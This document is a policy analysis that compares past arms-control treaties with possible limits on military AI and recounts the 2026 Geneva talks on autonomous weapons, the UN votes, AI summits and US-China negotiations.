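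The landmine ban required states to give up a weapon that many of them already owned. In 1997, 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Members have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) left in 2025 and 2026, the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

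Within days of leaving the landmine treaty, Poland announced plans to acquire 14.7 million mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). Finland destroyed its stockpile after joining in 2012 but now wants to buy a million mines for about €100 million, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty during the war, and it has produced 3D-printed mines that drones can drop.

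About 162 countries remain in the treaty, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict, so the ban hasn't collapsed. But a ban on a useful weapon is most secure among states that don't expect to need it. Scharre and Lamberth anticipated this in 2022, when they suggested that countries watching Ukraine might wonder whether international goodwill was worth a lasting military disadvantage.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers. For every five tons that Britain and the United States could each have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy had smaller shares. The treaty contained no inspections, perhaps because the governments assumed that they could watch each other's shipyards. It worked for 14 years. But a fixed ratio lasts only while the country with the smaller share accepts it, and Japan resented its share. In the mid-1930s, Japan walked out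 of the talks to renew the limits and let them expire.

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. It also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers in total (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Fears of nuclear arms race rise as US-Russia treaty expires*). Russia suspended inspections during the war in Ukraine, but the State Department estimated shortly before the treaty expired that Russia had not significantly exceeded the caps (CBS News, *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*). Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and "grossly violated".

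New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) recounts that Trump had turned down Russian President Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the limits while the two sides negotiated. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that real arms control had become impossible without China because its arsenal was growing so fast. China replied that its forces were not on the same scale as those of Russia and the United States. Both arguments have merit, since the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2035, up from about 200 in 2019, but Russia has roughly 4,300 and the United States 3,700.

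In Shenzhen in November, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that China would want the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in exchange for a halt to China's build-up.

New START shows that a limit between two powers weakens as a third catches up. Earlier treaties had the same problem. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because of missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia broke the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and both sides had complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same problem if a third country, or a company based in one, came close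 to matching them.

### Comparing AI with the six cases

The table below scores the six treaties and three possible AI limits on the four conditions. The scores are rough judgements, and several are debatable.

| Subject of the limit | Military value | Visibility to rivals | Who can make it | Civilian dependence on the technology | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Uncertain | Very low | Many states | High | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
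| Chemical weapons (1993) | Moderate | Low without inspectors | Many states | High | Members destroyed all declared stocks, with some hidden stocks and use |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Low, given the substitute | Moderate | Several states | Low | No army has fielded them |
| Landmines (1997) | High on a threatened border | Moderate | Almost anyone | Low | Most members comply, but five left |
| Large warships (1922) | High | High | A few naval powers | Low | Limits lasted 14 years |
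| Long-range nuclear forces (New START) | High, but extra warheads add little | High for missiles and bombers | A few states, two of them far ahead | Low | Expired in 2026 with no replacement |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Low, since autonomy can be a software setting | Dozens of states and some armed groups | High | Talks continue in Geneva |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Low | Very low | Nine nuclear states | None | US-China political commitment in 2024 |
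| Large-scale model training | Very high | Moderate | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Very high | No agreed limit |

Autonomous weapons most closely resemble landmines. A mine is itself a crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone comes near, without a person deciding to set it off. If the comparison holds, most countries would join a ban, the largest military powers would stay out, and members that came to fear an invasion would leave. Cheating would also be easier than with mines, because a state that secretly restocks mines has to make or buy millions of them, while a state that already owns drones may only have to install a software update.

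By these criteria too, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch is the easiest to agree, since few states would have to join and no civilian industry would suffer. But such control does have a little military value. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders, and a government that fears such an attack might be tempted to automate more of the process. The Biological Weapons Convention is a worrying precedent because violations of a launch ban would also be very hard for outsiders to detect. The reward for cheating would probably be smaller than under that treaty, though, and a state that automated its launch decision would risk its own survival.

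No single treaty resembles a limit on training large models. Large warships are similar in value, in how few builders there are and, to some extent, in visibility, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. But hospitals and banks have uses for AI that they never had for battleships. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to inspecting private industry, but its inspectors have a list of chemicals to work from, and chemical weapons were never the key to economic growth. A negotiator could reasonably borrow from both the naval treaty and the Convention, but should not expect the result to be as durable as either.

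### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put them under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied this episode for lessons about new technologies such as AI. They warn that it is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and that historians know much more about American thinking than Soviet thinking. So they base their lessons mainly on how the people involved formed their beliefs and made their decisions, rather than on the fact that the offer failed.

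A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal drew up the original plan, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer leading its expert consultants. They assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries would keep peaceful power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the arrangement broke down.

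Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could have stopped partway through, after learning a lot and giving up very little.

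The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order. States would destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States had, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each country would punish its own violators. Each plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan in December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

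A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin was committed to getting his own bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Many American officials also expected to stay ahead for years, though the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

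Proposals to put the most advanced AI under a single international authority would raise the same question of who gives up what first. One side might have to open its laboratories before the other shared anything. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal military strength would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find in 1946. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons then, so this obstacle is smaller now.

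Governments later had more success with smaller steps. The essayist signoregalilei (2026) notes in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the proposed authority and used partial measures to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, but there are now nine. The essayist concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly, and the nuclear record supports that. But the partial measures left thousands of warheads in place, so similar measures for AI would not be enough for anyone who thinks even one dangerous system is too many.

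### How far the nuclear analogy goes

People who defend the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons mostly rely on the fact that bitter enemies have agreed on limits before. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries signed the first SALT agreement in May 1972, while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

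The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement on the Seabed Treaty of 1971 by narrowing the ban and giving up inspections. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban all military equipment on the ocean floor and open every installation there to inspection. The United States refused because it relied on seabed sensors to track submarines and didn't want Soviet inspectors near them. They settled on a ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, which each side would check through its own observation. The treaty has held. Negotiators on AI could fairly easily narrow a ban to one use. Doing without inspections would be harder, because software is more difficult to observe from outside than a large nuclear base on the seabed.

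Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws three lessons from the nuclear record, the first two of which are encouraging. Shared norms can slow or even reverse the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Communities of experts can also push governments towards arms control, as American and Soviet scientists did when they discussed missile defence before their governments limited it in 1972.

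Maas's other lesson is that many military AI systems will be prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and too fast for anyone to step in. Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate. Human control is still worth having, because a person in the right place can stop an accident. In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. But Petrov had minutes to think and good reasons to doubt the computer. An officer who has learned to trust a more reliable system may not doubt it when it fails.

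Critics answer that the nuclear treaties depended on things that AI lacks, including a scarce material. This objection is decisive for drones and other small systems, whose software is easy to copy. It is weaker for the largest models, because training them requires advanced chips that few companies can make. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states might control those chips much as they control nuclear material, but warned that export controls could push excluded countries to make their own chips.

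Critics are right that private companies develop AI, but this doesn't invalidate the precedent, because chemical companies are private too and accept inspections. AI companies could lose more, though, depending on what an agreement restricts. A chemical company can give up nerve gas without hurting its main business, while a limit on training large models would restrict an AI company's main product. By contrast, a ban on AI control of nuclear launch would cost an AI company almost nothing.

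The speed of change is a more serious problem. Negotiators needed seven years to agree on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Seven years before December 2026, one of the best-known language models was GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page-long story. An AI treaty that took as long and relied on technical details would be out of date before anyone signed it. Delegates at the 1899 Hague conference relied on such a detail when they banned gas-filled projectiles, and Germany later released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore recommend that bans on new weapons focus on the intended effect, as the laser ban does. But that only works if outsiders can judge intent, and they often can't inspect the software.

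Zaidi and Dafoe also list a difference that may matter even more. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a cap without much fear. They see no such plateau for AI, where a better system might always bring another advantage. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, an essay introducing a paper written with Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, similarly argues that independent, cutting-edge AI will be essential to being a great power. If that is right, neither side would ever feel that its AI was good enough, so SALT is a poor guide to limits on AI capabilities.

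Some of the differences on that list have not lasted. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was more open and international than the secret nuclear programmes, but the leading American companies now guard their best models closely. They also noted that Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb does, and that future technologies might not come with such a clear warning. AI has still had no comparable event, so governments would have to act on a danger they disagree about.

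Kaspersen and Scharre (2024), in *AI & Warfare*, caution against applying traditional ideas about arms control, arms races and deterrence to AI, even though Scharre has done as much as anyone to collect the precedents. The nuclear analogy is most useful for AI in nuclear command, where governments own the systems, only nine states are involved, and the same fear of accidental war that led the superpowers to negotiate applies. It is least useful for training general-purpose models. The Cold War shows that hostility alone need not prevent an agreement with China, but it offers no example of two rivals limiting a technology that both expected to drive their whole economies.

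## Choosing a forum: the United Nations and other multilateral routes

The forums where governments could negotiate a ban on a use of AI differ mainly in who takes part and what happens when someone objects. The main military powers all belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and any of them can block its decisions. In the UN General Assembly a majority can outvote them, but the Assembly's resolutions on weapons are not binding. A group of willing countries can also write a treaty on its own, but that treaty would bind only the countries that join it.

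### The CCW talks, 2014 to 2026

CCW members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that their Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016 to continue the work. The main product of the early years was a list of 11 guiding principles, agreed in 2019. One of them, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, is that people must stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility can't pass to a machine. This principle seems to rule out few weapons, if any.

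Review conferences take place every five years. Before the December 2021 conference, a majority of members wanted curbs on killer robots for the first time, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents of a ban. The conference ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures.

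In 2023 the members gave the experts three years to draft "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so the instrument could be anything from a treaty to a page of advice. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings in those three years, which is not much time for such a contentious subject. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later gave delegates that figure (UN machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes because they skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

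Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. By March, ThePrint reported, in den Bosch was saying that states would realistically miss that deadline. The experts adopted their own text by consensus on September 4, but only after heavy cuts. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours proposing amendments and removed a requirement that a person check targets selected by AI before a strike. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, while the US delegation called the text a collective success.

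All of those delegates had an interest in agreeing, and the text was not binding. Even so, the states that wanted the weakest terms got most of what they asked for, because the others needed their consent.

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 16–20, 2026

Delegates in Geneva proposed three timetables for talks on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama and the ICRC wanted a protocol within a year. A more popular proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The United States suggested five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026). Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* counts 95 of the 128 members as supporters of a treaty.

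The conference couldn't start on any of this because Russia blocked the agenda on Monday morning. Russia wanted observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, to speak only at the end, and no other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Six hours later, the conference president was still looking for a solution. Russia's delegate promised "full, positive and constructive support", according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Much of the week's work then moved to closed meetings.

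The most detailed account of what happened there is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the commentary is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, square brackets surrounded all the operative parts, which is how diplomats mark words they haven't agreed on. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
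3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol". It would mostly specify and codify existing law, and develop further rules "where appropriate". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. During Friday night this became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then a similar instrument without the presumption.
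5. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases that were dropped in the last step. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Al Bayan, citing the Swiss foreign ministry, reports that Peru helped broker the final deal. The president announced it at about half past four.

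The experts' main task under the new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They are also to recommend what legal nature the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News. The members will settle its legal form only once the text is finished. A state that does not want a treaty can therefore object to the content for two years, and then object to making the result binding.

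Campaigners were upset about the loss of "negotiate", but the verb probably matters less than whether the mandate names the kind of document to be written. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee, at Russia's suggestion, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee's work became a legally binding treaty. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, whereas the experts in Geneva don't know what kind of document they are writing.

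The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. Another campaigner told KIOS it was a "nothing burger". The new mandate is a small step forward from the 2023 one, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But the mandate doesn't require them to prohibit anything, and the same states still have a veto.

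During the week, the members were also supposed to review how states were applying the convention's existing rules. Nakamitsu regretted that the procedural quarrels had prevented this at a time when more civilians are dying in wars.

### Who wanted what

Russia considers existing law sufficient. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how its forces keep them under human control. Campaigners say Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine, and the two explanations could both be true.

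The United States also opposed a binding mandate, but diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept, while the Russians had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, according to *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the Guardian's report. In September, the US delegation had asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It wanted states to use the time to clarify how the law of war applies to these weapons, and to describe their own practice voluntarily.

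Some of this delay is reasonable. For example, the experts never settled when a state that changes a weapon's software has to repeat its legal review, and a treaty would need to specify that. But settling such questions doesn't take five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have agreed on whole treaties in 15 months.

India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Clubic reports that India and South Korea supported the opponents of regulation. Singapore made a better argument for caution: a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons.

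Reports conflict on whether France and Germany supported new binding rules. According to Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, the Guardian reported that both countries opposed new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, reported that both were among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules.

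The two delegations' statements in September fit neither account well. France said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that it would accept whatever could get consensus. Germany wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument" and didn't mention legal force. During the November conference, France was trying to build support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. The two accounts may differ because a reporter could describe that mixture as either support for binding rules or resistance to a fully binding treaty.

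### How much China's willingness was worth

The Guardian also listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, which put China's stated position closer to Austria's than to that of the United States.

There are several reasons to discount it. On October 29, less than three weeks before the conference, China abstained on a General Assembly resolution that called for these negotiations. In September, its delegate asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, and did not mention a protocol or even an instrument. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls the Chinese position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

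China would also have kept control over the outcome. It wants to ban only weapons that meet all five conditions in its own definition. If other states had drafted a stricter protocol, China could have blocked it, and any protocol it let through would have bound it only once it ratified. A negotiating mandate would therefore have committed China only to two years of meetings. Because Russia was certain to object, China risked nothing by agreeing to one.

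Still, China could have joined the objectors and apparently didn't. An abstention also doesn't rule out China joining later. It abstained in 2013 when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the export of conventional weapons, but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but Trump withdrew the signature in 2019.

An easy way to find out what China wants would be to ask its delegates, early in 2027, whether they would ban a weapon that meets only three or four of their five conditions. If they say no, we can learn little from China's willingness to have a protocol.

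### The consensus rule in practice

The CCW has a poor record of producing new law, and its consensus rule may be only part of the reason. The Guardian reported that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That slightly overstates the problem, since members agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

The United States, Russia and China come to Geneva partly because the consensus rule means nobody there can outvote them, and supporters of a treaty value their presence. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Germany, Italy and Brazil described the CCW as the right place for the work. Russia, which has an interest in keeping the talks where it has a veto, told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be counterproductive.

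Supporters of a treaty had another option inside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states in August to use a procedural route if consensus failed, and Panama suggested exploring Article 8. That article allows a majority of members, numbering at least 18, to call a special conference on a new protocol. The 95 supporters could easily meet that threshold. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so the objectors could still claim a veto over the protocol.

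### Votes in the General Assembly

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and disarmament resolutions go first to its First Committee, where the same countries vote on a draft. The committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

- In 2023 it approved the United Nations' first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, China abstained and the United States voted in favour.
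- In 2024 the result was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.
- In 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The official United Nations record shows the United States voting against, with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while China abstained.
- In October 2026 it was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The same five countries voted against, and China abstained again.

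The resolutions have become more demanding over four years, but support has hardly changed, with around 160 countries voting yes each time. The first resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General. The 2025 version called on CCW members to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 version called for negotiations.

Some of those governments are less supportive than their votes suggest. India opposed the 2023 resolution and voted for the 2025 one as a whole, but then asked in Geneva for more deliberation. South Korea also voted for the 2025 resolution, but sided with the opponents a year later. A yes vote in New York doesn't commit a government to anything, so the 95 countries that supported a treaty in Geneva are a better guide to how many would negotiate one.

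The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) summarises two more AI resolutions that the Assembly voted on in December 2025. One dealt with military AI in general and did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, while China neither opposed it nor abstained.

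The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, but it now said that this one "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The planned three days of talks would probably not have hurt American forces, so the United States seems to have been objecting to the UN as a place for making rules about AI.

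In the other resolution, 118 states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the wording. Nine states voted against, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China, and 44 abstained.

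The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so their opposition to the resolution seems odd at first. One likely reason is its scope, which includes the whole system of sensors, computers and radio links behind a launch decision. Nuclear powers also tend to dislike resolutions that mention eliminating their weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* describes the opposition as a sign of grave danger. The opposition at least suggests that these governments prefer to write such promises themselves.

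### Summits and declarations

Outside the UN, governments have held two series of summits that end in voluntary declarations. One is about military AI. At its first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" on responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a somewhat more detailed "blueprint for action", including the United States but not China. The hosts postponed the third from September 2025 to February 2026, according to SIPRI.

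Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in Spain, signed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. BTW Media reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", meaning that each country wants everyone to be careful but fears being careful alone. That would be a fair description of a treaty on drones, but it doesn't explain well why a country would refuse to sign a declaration that imposed no obligations.

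The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation* argues that smaller powers should continue these summits however much the United States and China take part, and could use them to train officers and agree on common rules. That seems right, since Canada and South Korea gain something from testing their weapons to the same standard, but the summits are no longer a way to engage the United States or China.

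The other series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and deals mostly with civilian AI. The United States and China both signed the first declaration. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the United States signed the ministers' statement, but China attended without signing it. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both signed in New Delhi in February 2026.

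Over that period the summits largely moved away from their original subject, serious harm from the most advanced models. The Paris text was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the Delhi text was about spreading its benefits. None of the declarations prohibits any use of AI. The two governments agreed most easily at the beginning, when the danger was new to them and nobody had proposed anything specific, and again in Delhi, when the topic had become less awkward.

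### A convention, a dialogue and a Chinese proposal

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a legally binding convention on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed at once, under Biden, but China has not signed. The convention obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. But it doesn't cover national defence, and parties don't have to apply it to national security. It therefore doesn't help with the uses that rivals fear most, and China is unlikely to be attracted to a convention about democracy anyway.

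In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to advise it. States agreed to this without a vote, partly because they limited both bodies to non-military matters. But when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments. The Dialogue could still help states reach a shared understanding of risks such as models that help people make biological weapons, but it can't discuss military uses of AI, such as in drones.

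In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and China published an action plan for global AI governance. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That message appeals to poorer countries, which worry less about autonomous weapons than about having no AI industry, no chips and no say in how AI is governed. The plan deals mainly with development, infrastructure, standards and safety, and offers little to a negotiator who wants to prohibit a particular military use.

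In the United States, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China takes the benefits of international agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing the obligations. It concludes that rules of the kind China proposes would hurt the United States disproportionately. The worry about enforcement is legitimate, especially for an organisation based in Shanghai. It is a reason to require inspections and reject vague promises, but the United States has been voting against UN talks that involve neither.

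Chinese officials can make a similar complaint in reverse. The rich democracies wrote the Council of Europe convention, and the United States wrote its own Political Declaration on military AI in 2023 and then collected signatures. Officials in Beijing probably see both as rules that others wrote before inviting China to join. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the two countries moving further apart over that summer's meetings.

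### What the United States and China have each joined

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| US-led Political Declaration on military AI | 2023 | Joined | Did not join |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul | May 2024 | Joined | Did not join |
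| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Joined | Did not join |
| Paris statement on inclusive AI | February 2025 | Did not join | Joined |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI | December 2025 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
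| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | Against | Not against |
| Declaration on military AI, Spain | February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Joined | Joined |
| CCW experts' text on autonomous weapons | September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons | October 2026 | Against | Abstained |
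| CCW two-year mandate | November 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

Under Biden, the United States joined every text in the table, and under Trump it has refused most of them. China has been more consistent, tending to avoid American-led texts and to abstain when others vote to restrict autonomous weapons.

The texts that both governments joined have little in common except that none would force either to give anything up. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued in August 2026 that both powers were abandoning attempts at restraint. That is a bit too strong, since both let the CCW talks continue in November, but in the previous three years neither had accepted a multilateral limit that would require it to give up a weapon.

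### A veto, or a treaty without the main powers

States that want binding rules must now decide whether to stay in the CCW. Løvold thinks the serious ones will have to leave. Al Bayan cites other observers who would wait to see whether the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty.

The usual model for taking negotiations outside the CCW is the ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, which is the 15 months Docherty refers to. The United States, Russia and China stayed out.

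That treaty has more than 100 members and has had some influence on outsiders. Disapproval of cluster munitions has affected companies and cautious governments more than it has affected armies at war. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the controversy. But Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine, the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

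A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the CCW would probably have less effect on armies than the one on cluster munitions. Cluster bombs have no civilian use, so a bank or supplier can easily refuse to be involved, but an autonomous drone may consist of ordinary cameras, motors and chips with different software. The treaty would also start with fewer members than the UN General Assembly votes suggest. South Africa opposes moving the negotiations out of the CCW, and Poland, which has just left the landmine ban treaty, abstained in the 2025 vote on autonomous weapons.

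A third route, which campaigners could make more of, is to negotiate a text by consensus and take it to a vote in the General Assembly if a few states block it. The Arms Trade Treaty was adopted this way. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on the last day of a UN consensus conference in March 2013, so its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. All the powers had helped to draft the treaty, but none of them could veto it in the Assembly. If the experts in Geneva have a good text by late 2028 and one or two states refuse to make it binding, the others could take it to the General Assembly too.

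The United States and Russia also know the precedent, which weakens this plan. If they expect a vote in New York, they have even more reason to keep substance out of the Geneva text, as they did in September. And like a treaty written in Oslo, one adopted over their objections wouldn't bind them.

The choice depends on whose weapons a government fears. A treaty outside the CCW could help a country worried about drones in the hands of its neighbours, or of militias that buy from them, as long as those neighbours and their suppliers join. It would do very little for a country that wants to restrain American or Chinese forces if neither the United States nor China signs. That country has reason to stay in the CCW until 2028, with low expectations, while the United States and China deal with each other directly.

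## Negotiating directly: the record of US–China talks

The United States and China have discussed AI at seven main meetings since November 2023, five between presidents and two between officials. These have produced one written promise about a use of AI, the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima. Everything else both governments have put in writing about AI concerns further communication, including the channel for warning each other of incidents.

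After a meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout, and leaves out whatever it likes. A point that appears in both readouts is good evidence of a real agreement, because each government has acknowledged it to its own public. An official's remark on television is much weaker evidence. Nothing in the table below is legally binding.

| Meeting | What both governments put in writing about AI | What only one side said | What either has to do |
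|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | They will hold government talks on AI | US: the talks are for dealing with the risks of advanced AI | Hold talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | They exchanged views on AI risks and governance | US: China misuses AI. China: the US is holding back its AI industry | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi: criticism of US export controls | Keep a political commitment |
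| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing specific | China: the presidents agreed to hold an AI dialogue. Bessent, on television: a protocol will keep AI models away from non-state actors | Hold talks, on China's account |
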